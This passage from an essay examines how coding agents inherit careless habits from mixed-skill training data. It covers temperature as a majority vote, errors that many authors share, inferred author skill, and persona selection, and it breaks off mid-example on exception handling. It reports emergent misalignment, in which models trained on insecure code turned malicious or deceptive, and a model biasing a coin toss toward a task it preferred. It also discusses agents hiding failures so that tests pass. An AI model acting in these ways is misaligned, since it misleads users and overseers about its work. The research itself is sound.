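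A developer who wants a model to write fewer swallowed exceptions can search the training data for them and remove that code without knowing who wrote it. Authorship would matter more for habits that no analyzer can detect in a finished file, such as checking which database is live before running a command. To teach those habits, a developer might have to select people with good judgment and record how they work.

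A growing share of flawed code may have no human author. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people alone. Users chose when to rely on the agent, so differences between projects or tasks could explain part of the gap, and the researchers counted the problems with Semgrep, which misses some flaws. Sessions in which agents wrote almost all the committed code grew from under 20% of the total to over 50% within eight months. Much of that code is now in public repositories, where people building the next training corpus will find it alongside code by beginners and experts.

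## How imitation combines authors of different skill

A model trained on a mixture of beginners', experts' and agents' code learns to assign each continuation a probability that reflects how often the various authors chose it. If the model picks its output at random according to these probabilities, it performs better than the beginners and worse than the experts. If it favors its most probable choices, it can outperform every author in the data, or do worse than most of them. Which of these happens depends less on how many authors were unskilled than on whether those authors made the same mistakes.

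### The average author

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the simplest case. Suppose that *k* authors all face the same situations, and that author *i* responds to situation *x* with answer *y* with probability fᵢ(y|x). The corpus contains the answers but not the names, and each author is equally likely to have written any example. Over many examples, the pretraining penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the corpus. A perfect imitator therefore learns the average of its authors' choices:

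f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Suppose three engineers regularly face the failed migration. The most careful one investigates 90% of the time, and the other two 50% and 40%. A model that imitates all three perfectly will investigate 60% of the time, which is better than two of the engineers and worse than the third.

The general result follows from the same arithmetic. Give every answer a score, and let R(f) be the average score of someone who answers according to *f*. The model's score is then the mean of its authors' scores:

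R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

In this setting, the model's score is an average of its authors' scores, so it can't exceed the best author's score and can equal it only if all the authors are equally good. This makes the author-expertise hypothesis true almost by definition. Each weak author lowers the model's score in proportion to their share of the data.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

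Temperature, written τ, is a sampling setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable choices. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most probable answer approaches 100%. The proofs by Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula that has the same limit. Since the learned probabilities are an average over authors, the most probable answer is the one that would win a vote in which each author could split their vote among several answers. In the example with three engineers, investigating wins with 60%. At a very low temperature the model would investigate almost every time, more often than even the engineer who does so 90% of the time.

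Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can beat all its authors at a low enough temperature exactly when the winner of this vote scores better on average than the best author. They described two such situations. In one, a single author knows the right answer but sometimes gives a random one. The random answers are spread over all the options, so the right answer still gets the most votes, and a low temperature removes the mistakes. In the other, each author is competent in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. Even if only one author in ten understands databases, a correct answer wins on a database question, because that author votes only for correct answers and the other nine spread their votes over all the options.

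Both proofs assume that people who don't know the answer guess at random. For programmers this is a strong assumption.

### Chess players who beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game as text, without ratings, rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

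At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players in this way. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance only from 37.8% to 39.95%, but the gain was more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time, up from 23%. It seems to have outperformed the players it learned from largely by avoiding their worst blunders at decisive moments.

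This pattern might matter for coding agents, whose tasks also consist mainly of routine steps, with an occasional decision that can ruin the whole task, such as whether to force a failed migration. A vote among authors would help with that decision if those who chose badly all made different mistakes. There are many ways to blunder in chess, but someone who wants to get past a failed migration quickly has only a few obvious options, so bad choices are more likely to coincide.

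The researchers attribute the third model's failure to less diverse training data. They measured diversity by the entropy of the players' moves in common positions, which is higher when players choose a wider variety of moves. It fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random mistakes, because the stronger player knows things that never show in the weaker player's moves.

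That is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it. The researchers could measure diversity only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. There may also be a limit to how well such a small model can play without seeing the board, since both successful models stopped at a rating of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. They describe this kind of improvement as the removal of errors and present no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert could not have found.

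### The same vote with two kinds of mistake

An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of mistake matters. Suppose programmers have responded to an error in five ways. In case A, 40% of the answers in the corpus give the same bad fix, and four good fixes account for 15% each. In case B, 40% of the answers give the same good fix, and four bad fixes account for 15% each. Applying the temperature formula to whole answers gives the following results.

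| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 40% | 64% | 93% |
| Each of the other four answers | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Chance of a good fix in case A | 60% | 36% | 7% |
| Chance of a good fix in case B | 40% | 64% | 93% |

At τ = 0.5, for example, the formula squares each probability. The leading answer gets 0.16 and the other four get 0.0225 each, so the leading answer has 64% of the total.

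Most authors in case A were right, but case A produces the worse model at low temperature because the authors who were wrong agreed with one another and those who were right did not. In case B most authors were wrong, but in different ways, so the vote removes nearly all of their mistakes. Averaging over authors does not remove a shared error, which is a mistake that many authors make in the same way. Lowering the temperature makes a shared error more frequent if it is also the most common answer.

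In practice, a language model applies the temperature to one token at a time rather than to whole answers, which can change the outcome. Suppose all four good fixes in case A begin with the same token, perhaps because each starts by querying the table, and the bad fix begins with a different one. The good fixes then have 60% of the probability on the first token, and their share rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 84% at τ = 0.25. The model chooses among the four good fixes only later, when the bad one is no longer an option. Good practice may thus win at low temperature if it has a common first step, even when the details vary. Looking at the data before changing anything might be such a step, if enough authors wrote it down.

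### Programmers who fail together

Engineers have long wanted to know whether programmers make the same mistakes. If they don't, engineers can have several teams write the same program, run all the versions and accept the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more.

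Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. The published statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

The faults that Knight and Leveson describe in detail suggest that shared faults differ in kind from those found in single programs. Faults in single programs included typing the wrong array index and forgetting to set a function's result on one path. The shared faults were subtler misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Experience did not reliably prevent such faults, since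 the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs.

One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the same should apply to public code, much of which people compile or run before publishing. Shared errors would then make up a higher proportion of the mistakes left for a model to learn from than of the mistakes people make as they type.

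In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by coding agents. They combined five agent tools with 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million later tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs from different companies' models made this mistake in all three languages.

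Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Hardly any other program failed the same tests, so voting corrected almost all of its failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs, which a majority vote cannot correct.

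Repeated samples from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) examined programming problems on which a model wrote at least three incorrect programs. Two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, wrote five or more wrong programs that behaved identically on every test for 31% and 49% of these problems, respectively. In such cases, choosing the most common behavior would often select the mistake.

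Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, call this the "popularity trap". They collected ten attempts at repairing real Java bugs from each of ten small open models, then tried various rules for choosing ten attempts to test. Choosing the attempts that most resembled the others found a working repair for at most 25 bugs, while taking one attempt from each model found repairs for 97. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because ten near-copies give little more than one chance to be right, but popularity was still clearly a poor guide to quality.

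The same pattern appears outside code. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them. These comparisons can't show whether a shared error came from human authors or from similar training methods.

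### Which beginners' habits are shared

None of these experiments sorts beginners' habits into shared and scattered ones, but the habits themselves give some indication of which are which. Swallowing an exception takes two or three lines that look almost the same in any program, while a proper repair depends on the cause. Duplicate addresses call for a query and perhaps a conversation with the shop's owner, a lost connection may call for another attempt, and a missing file may mean that an earlier step failed. Because the good responses vary more than the bad one, as in case A, an agent could learn to silence errors even if most of the people in its data dealt with them properly.

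Different people probably make the same omissions for a similar reason. People who check which database is live before running a command do it in many different ways, while those who skip the check all leave out the same step. Destructive shortcuts also tend to be uniform, since a tool usually has one option that forces a command through.

The most obvious beginner mistakes are more likely to be scattered. They include misspelled names, misplaced brackets, wrong variables and desperate random edits to a program that won't run. Low temperature should remove many of these. The resulting agent might write code that looks like an expert's on the surface but still contains the empty exception handlers, a more confusing combination than either kind of human author would usually produce.

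Excluding beginners from the data would not necessarily help with the shared habits, since experienced developers swallow exceptions too, as Asaduzzaman and colleagues found. At low temperature, removing the beginners would change the model's usual answer only if it made a different answer the most common. If silencing the error fell from 40% of the responses to 30% and each good repair rose only from 15% to 17.5%, the model would still usually silence the error.

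### Choosing the right author and combining several

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources: "skill denoising" (their term for the vote), "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They tested all three by training language models on statements about fictional people and places, so the models could not already know the answers.

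Skill denoising requires the authors' errors to be independent. In the experiment, each simulated author knew a random part of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 authors who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single author, as the averaging result predicts.

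Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that in reality people who lack expertise often share misconceptions. Skill selection can get around this problem because it depends on who writes about what. For two authors *a* and *b*, let g(a|x) be the probability that a text about situation *x* comes from *a*, and let rₓ(fₐ) be the average score of *a*'s answers in that situation. The model can beat both authors without lowering the temperature only if

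E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test situations. In words, each author must tend to write more about the subjects on which they are better than the other.

Suppose a database engineer and a web developer each correctly answer 90% of the questions in their own field and 30% of the questions in the other's field. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each would score 60%. If each writes 80% of the texts about their own field, a model that imitates the mixture will score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each writes only 20% of the texts about their own field, the model will score 42%.

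It isn't obvious which of these is closer to the truth for software errors. Database engineers surely write more about databases than other people do. But people often post an error message because they don't understand it, while someone who recognizes the problem fixes it and publishes nothing. Forum answers and careful incident reports like GitLab's add to the experts' share of the writing. That share may well differ between a common beginner's error and a failure that only occurs in large live systems, where the experts' records are mostly private.

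Skill generalization means answering a question that none of the authors could answer alone. It requires their knowledge to fit together in some common structure and the training data to include enough examples of facts being combined. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts known to different authors. Their model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. An agent might similarly combine one author's description of a forcing option with another's account of a missing backup and conclude that the command is too dangerous. The experiment suggests that combining facts is harder than repeating what either author wrote, and that reasoning in writing helps.

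### Unequal authors, long tasks and later training

The averaging formula gives every author the same weight, but pretraining adds up the penalty over tokens, so someone who publishes a million lines has a thousand times the influence of someone who publishes a thousand. A snippet copied into many projects also counts many times. Removing near-duplicate files reduces this repetition for whole files, but probably not for a three-line exception handler that appears in otherwise different programs.

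A developer could deliberately give better authors more weight. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did this for simulated games and robots without knowing in advance who was skilled. Their method needs only a record of which examples came from the same person. It assumes that a person with expertise ρ, a number between 0 and 1, acts according to

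ρ · (ideal choice) + (1 − ρ) · (random choice),

and estimates the ideal choices and everyone's ρ together. In a simulated game with obstacles, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, ordinary imitation earned an average score of 0.18 and the new method earned 0.91.

The gains were smaller with data from real people, who steered a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. Both methods succeeded in 78% of attempts with data from all six operators, but ordinary imitation succeeded in only 66% with data from just the two best. The full dataset was three times as large, so the additional examples evidently made up for their lower quality. Removing weaker authors can therefore reduce overall performance.

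The method also treats lack of skill as random noise. If many authors make the same mistake, their agreement could make them look like experts, and the method might give the mistake more weight. A more recent paper, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), includes queries to humans in its approach. In its tests on a simulated walking robot, the estimates of expertise became less accurate when there were few demonstrators and all of them performed poorly. Neither paper tests its approach on code.

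The context also changes how much weight each skill level gets, because a model may infer from it how skilled the author probably is. Some chess models take skill as an explicit input, including the one in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

The theory is also limited because it scores each answer separately and assumes that test situations resemble those in training. A coding agent makes a long series of choices, each affecting the next situation, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the people in its training data rarely recorded. The chess models did play whole games, but the rules limited them to legal chess positions. A coding agent that has half-completed a migration may be in a state that nobody has written about.

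Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave later training out of their analysis, which is the most important limit on applying it to current agents. Supervised fine-tuning adds new examples that may have very different authors, and reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, regardless of how many people wrote it. After these stages, the model's probabilities no longer represent an average of the original authors, even at a temperature of 1.

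Users also have limited control over temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0, because lower values may cause the model to loop or reason less well. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model no longer supports the setting, and the developer Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores it. But later training can have an effect similar to low temperature by concentrating probability on a few responses. These may include silencing an error if the check accepts it.

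## How the prompt and surrounding code select a skill level

A model usually has some evidence about whose work it is continuing. A file with variables called `data2` and `data_final`, several commented-out print statements and an empty exception handler probably came from a beginner or someone in a hurry, and its next line probably will too. A model that uses such clues predicts better than one that gives every author the same weight in every situation, so pretraining should favor using them. The same agent might then work carefully in one project and carelessly in another, with no change to its parameters.

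### A hidden skill level

Suppose that authors differ in a skill level *s*, which the text never states. The probability that a context *x* continues with *y* is then

p(y|x) = Σₛ p(y|x, s) · p(s|x).

The first factor is how often authors of skill *s* would continue *x* with *y*. The second is the probability that the author of *x* has skill *s*. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to p(x|s) · p(s), which is how often authors of skill *s* write *x* times how common those authors are in the corpus.

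Here is an example with invented numbers. Careless authors wrote 30% of the corpus and swallow half of the exceptions they meet, while careful authors swallow 10%. With no clues about the author, the model swallows an exception 22% of the time. Suppose the open file contains an empty handler, and that such handlers occur in 30% of careless authors' files but only 5% of careful authors' files. The probability that the author is careless then rises from 30% to 72%, and the chance that the model swallows the next exception rises to 39%.

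More clues of this kind would raise the figure, but never above 50%, because they only move weight from one group to the other. If a model silences errors more often than the careless authors did, there must be another cause, such as a low temperature or reward training.

The empty handler could also have an effect unrelated to skill. Good engineers who join a project tend to follow its conventions, so even careful authors may swallow more exceptions in a file that already does so. In the formula, this changes p(y|x, s) instead of p(s|x). The output looks the same either way, so most experiments on sloppy context are hard to interpret.

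### Chess models and weak players

Chess offers the cleanest tests of skill inference because players have ratings. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) infers skill explicitly, using a separate model for each skill group. It adds up the surprisal, −log p, that each model assigns to the moves played so far. Only the model with the lowest total is used to predict the next move, which amounts to setting p(s|x) to 1 for that model's skill level.

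An ordinary language model seems to learn something similar without being told to. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in 16 million game records from Lichess. A simple classifier using the larger model's internal state could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network.

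The model's estimate of skill also affected its play. It won 69.6% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen calculated the average difference between the model's internal states in games by strong and weak players. Adding this "skill vector" to the model's internal states during play raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games.

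Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. This fits the results, but the skill vector recovered only about half of the loss. The rest may have a simpler cause, such as a lack of similar positions in the training data.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined whether a chess model loses information about the position when it plays badly. They used Maia-2, which predicts human moves and receives the player's rating as an input, so it does not have to infer skill. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one, and trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal state. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating, so information about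 the threats was present even when the model chose a move that ignored them.

Retraining only the last layer of the chess model Maia-2, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. If coding models work in a similar way, a model that swallows an exception may still have the knowledge to find its cause. The comparison is loose because Maia-2 was trained specifically to reproduce weak players' mistakes.

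### Bugs in the surrounding code

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test on code, in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, changed one operator to its opposite, such as plus to minus, and cut each solution off at a line after the change. This gave them 1,896 unfinished programs. They also used real contest entries, pairing the first half of a rejected program with the first half of the same person's accepted one. The figures below are for a 2-billion-parameter version of the open model CodeGen.

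| What the model received | Altered HumanEval solutions | Real contest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and correct beginning | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Problem and faulty beginning | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Problem with the partial solution removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |

Dinh and colleagues argue that a good model should at worst ignore a faulty beginning, and so do no worse than with no beginning. This model did worse, but it had to keep the faulty line and could write only what came after it, which sometimes makes a correct program difficult or impossible to write. When another model first rewrote the most suspicious line, the success rate on the altered solutions rose from 3.1% to 24.9%.

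The contest entries make an explanation based on skill less likely. The same person wrote both beginnings, which differed by at most 20 characters, excluding spaces and comments. Apart from the bug, almost nothing in the text suggested a weaker programmer. The experiment therefore shows that one error in the context can lead to a failed program, but it doesn't show a general shift toward careless work. The models were also small and old, whereas a current coding agent can run the program, see that it fails and edit the faulty line.

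In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) left the bug out of the prompt. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and fixes from open-source Java projects, gave each model all the code before the faulty line, and compared the next line it wrote with the original bug and the later fix. GPT-4o exactly reproduced the bug in 152 cases and the fix in 151. GPT-4 reproduced 59 bugs and 67 fixes, and the smaller Gemma-7B reproduced 18 and 34. GPT-4 matched the correct code on about 30% of ordinary lines of similar structure, compared with 12% of the fixes.

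Guo and colleagues interpret the exact matches as memorization, which is plausible because Defects4J draws on public code that models have probably seen in both its buggy and fixed versions. The bugs had appeared in official releases and were often hard for developers to notice, so the code around them was presumably competent. A model that matched the skill level of that code would not be expected to make a beginner's mistake. The results fit better with a model that recognizes a particular file and recalls one of its two versions.

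### The wording of the request

A request also contains clues about the person who wrote it. In *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks*, Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite the descriptions of all 164 HumanEval problems in basic and in advanced English. Each model then attempted both versions.

| | Solved from basic English | Solved from advanced English |
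|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.5% | 93.9% |

All three models solved more problems with advanced wording, but Gemini solved 26 more and the others only five and four more. The study also rated how advanced the Python features in each solution were. That rating changed significantly only for GPT-4o, although it should have shown the clearest effect if a model was matching its code to the user's apparent skill.

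A more ordinary explanation is that simplifying a technical description makes it less precise. The simplification also only partly succeeded. The study rated each text by its hardest word, and most of the "basic" descriptions were still upper-intermediate. English proficiency is a poor guide to programming skill anyway, since many excellent engineers write English as a second or third language.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) uses a model's internal states to measure how expert it infers a user to be. The measure is based on the average difference between the states produced by sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and those produced by beginners' statements. In three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the measure usually rose when users mentioned a profession relevant to their question. Adding the difference to a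 model's internal state raised the reading level of its answers. In a simulated hiring task, adding it raised the share of candidates that the smallest model accepted from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%.

These models evidently represent how competent a person seems, and this can influence their behavior. In some models, race and income also shifted the measure, though they are bad clues to competence. However, the person being judged is the user or the job candidate, while the formula concerns the author of the continuation. A good tutor can use simpler words with a beginner without writing worse code. Fuentes and Mueller did not test whether the models wrote worse code for people who seemed less expert.

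### Training on insecure code

A prompt affects a single session, but fine-tuning can change which kind of author a model resembles in all later sessions. The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it (summarized in *Follow the Gradient*, 2026). The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model.

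The experiment had two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second control matters more because its code was also insecure but implied something different about its author. A teacher who writes a vulnerable example on request is doing their job, while someone who adds a vulnerability to a customer's program unasked is either malicious or incompetent.

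Later studies found limits to the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models could learn to write the insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned if training stopped early enough. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior after the insecure code. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared on the standard questions, but some returned when the prompt resembled the original coding task. The extra training had apparently weakened the bad persona (the kind of author or character that a model's output is consistent with) without removing it.

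### The persona selection model

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used results like these to build a general account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

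They apply the same reasoning to code quality. A pretrained model is trained on both good and bad code and may be able to write good code, but it often writes worse code because good code is not always the most probable continuation. On this view, later training mostly draws out an ability the model already has. This resembles the Maia-2 result, in which a small change recovered strong moves from a model that had been playing weakly.

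Some of their evidence comes from other odd effects of narrow training. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Other evidence comes from inside the models. The direction in a model's internal state that separates the Assistant from other characters exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

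Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior personas explain. A small share of internal features appear only after the later training, so that training does more than select among the old personas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to treating models as human-like and argues that researchers should explain the insecure-code effect through general properties of the training data, such as how similar the examples look to the original model. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true for now, but argues that long reasoning and heavy reinforcement learning add machinery that has little to do with personas. This seems a serious limitation for coding agents, which undergo a lot of reinforcement learning, though a persona might still influence which options a model considers and which one it picks.

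### Careless authors and malicious ones

The objection most relevant to novice habits comes from a commenter in *the persona selection model*, a discussion of the proposal on the online forum LessWrong. The commenter pointed out that most insecure code is written by well-meaning people who don't know better. If the models had stayed harmless after training on it, the theory could have explained that equally well by saying they had adopted the persona of an unskilled but decent developer.

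Another participant replied that the training examples don't look like accidents. In each one, the user supplies an unfinished program, and the model fills in a few lines that include a vulnerability. The participant estimated that about a sixth of the examples add `chmod 777`, a command that lets every user of a machine read, change and run a file, although nobody asked for it. The critic answered that people do exactly this to make permission errors go away. If so, one of the habits in the dataset resembles swallowing an exception.

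Both sides may be partly right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.1% of authors are malicious and write code like this 50% of the time, 30% are careless and write it 10% of the time, and the rest are careful and write it 1% of the time. After one example, the weight on malicious authors rises about thirteenfold, but only to 1.3%, while the weight on careless authors rises from 30% to 80%. The theory would then predict a little more malice and much more carelessness. The usual tests for emergent misalignment measure malice and would not detect that a model had also stopped checking its work.

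To learn about novice habits, researchers would have to train a model on honest mistakes and then look for carelessness in unrelated tasks. The nearest result is also in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where training on subtly wrong answers made models slightly more misaligned than training on obviously wrong ones. This might mean that errors can have wide effects without looking outrageous, although the researchers generated these errors deliberately, and a subtle error may look more like deception than ignorance. In the same work, training on a small number of correct examples, even from a different subject, was enough to suppress the misalignment.

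Improta and colleagues trained a model on ordinary flawed code but measured only the functions it wrote, so their result can't show whether the carelessness spread to other behavior. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) provides a way to measure such spread. It compared how often a trained persona appeared inside and outside its training setting, and found that the two rates often follow a regular relationship when training can change the whole model. Researchers could make the same comparison for a persona learned from beginners' code.

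### An expert assistant in a novice's project

Developers train coding agents to act as competent engineers, but users use them on projects of every quality. The persona selection model does not clearly predict how a competent Assistant will behave in a beginner's repository. If the Assistant is the author of everything the agent writes, the repository is only evidence about the user, and an expert who sees a beginner's code should become more careful. But an agent also writes lines in the middle of existing files, where the most probable author of the next line is the beginner who wrote the previous one.

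When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the text `{prompt}`, it apparently treated the conversation as part of a Python script and continued the script instead of answering as the Assistant. But the Assistant's traits can also affect text that someone else is supposed to be writing. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a user's message about a coin toss that would decide its next task, 88% of the time it chose the outcome that led to a task it preferred, and 1% of the time it chose the other outcome. The model it was built from generally showed no such preference. The Assistant's carefulness might carry over into such text as well.

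In the earlier example, suppose the later training reduces the starting weight on careless authors from 30% to 2%. The same empty handler then raises that weight to only 11%, and the chance of swallowing the next exception rises from about 11% to 14%, compared with 22% to 39% before the later training. A messy project would still influence the agent, but much less. The agent's own failed attempts also become part of its context and could add to the evidence of low skill.

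This is inference, since none of these experiments placed an agent trained as an expert in projects that differ only in who appears to have written them. A test would need two versions of the same repository that behave identically and contain no bugs. One would have clear names and sensible commit messages, and the other would look like a beginner's work. Neither could contain swallowed exceptions, because the agent might copy them as a convention. If the agent investigated the failed migration less often in the beginner's version, inferred skill would be a good explanation.

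### Telling the model that it is an expert

Opening the prompt with a sentence such as "You are a senior database engineer" is an obvious way to try to select a higher skill level, but the results are mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference. However, irrelevant details about the persona lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in some cases, and the paper's remedies for this worked only in the largest models.

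Newer work is less favorable to expert roles, particularly for code. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that expert roles lowered accuracy in every subject group on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores open-ended answers out of ten, long expert descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information. Coding had the largest reported loss, at 0.65 points. The paper suggests that the extra instructions interfere with abilities learned in pretraining.

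*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. The four differed little overall, and the roles mainly changed how the answers were written. The roles did best in advisory subjects such as medicine and psychology, where professional framing is part of what people want from an answer.

The formula predicts roughly these small gains for a model that already acts as a competent assistant. In the messy project above, the weight on careless authors was only 11%, so even a perfect expert prompt could reduce the chance of a swallowed exception only from about 14% to 10%. A real prompt would do less, because claiming to be an expert is weak evidence of being one. The same prompt might help a purely pretrained model much more, since its weight on careless authors in that project was 72%.

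These studies scored answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about whether an expert role would make an agent check a database before forcing a migration. The role also doesn't give the agent any facts about the database that it may lack.

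## Error handling: copied habit or product of reward

In some of the best-known complaints about how coding agents handle errors, critics blame reinforcement learning rather than beginners' code. This explanation is plausible because a program can pass a test by hiding a failure, when reporting it would make the test fail. But the evidence is mostly programmers' impressions, and the few relevant measurements don't all agree. Complaints that agents handle too few errors are also worth separating from complaints that they handle too many, because either fault can hide the same failure.

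### Four responses to a failed query

Suppose that the agent in the migration example has found the duplicate accounts and writes a Python script to clean them up. The script counts each customer's orders and deletes the account if there are none:

```python
for customer in duplicates:
    orders = db.count_orders(customer)
    if orders == 0:
        db.delete_account(customer)
```

The database is busy, and one of the counting queries times out. Python programmers can put a risky line in a `try` block and their response to a failure in an `except` block, which Java calls a `catch` block. Good handling here stops the script:

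```python
    try:
        orders = db.count_orders(customer)
    except QueryTimeout as err:
        raise CleanupStopped(customer) from err
```

The new exception identifies the customer and keeps the original error attached, and the script ends before the deletion. Without a `try` block, the script would also have stopped, but with a less helpful message, so leaving an exception alone is often reasonable.

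A swallowed exception lets the script continue as if nothing had happened:

```python
    except QueryTimeout:
        pass
```

The variable `orders` still holds the previous customer's count. If that count is zero, the script deletes the current customer's account, even though it may have dozens of orders.

An over-broad catch responds to every kind of failure in the same way:

```python
    except Exception:
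        wait_and_retry(customer)
```

Waiting makes sense when the database is busy, but this handler also catches the error from a misspelled column name, so the script keeps retrying a query that can never work.

A fallback is a substitute value or code path that a program uses when the intended one fails. It is silent if nobody can tell that the substitution happened:

```python
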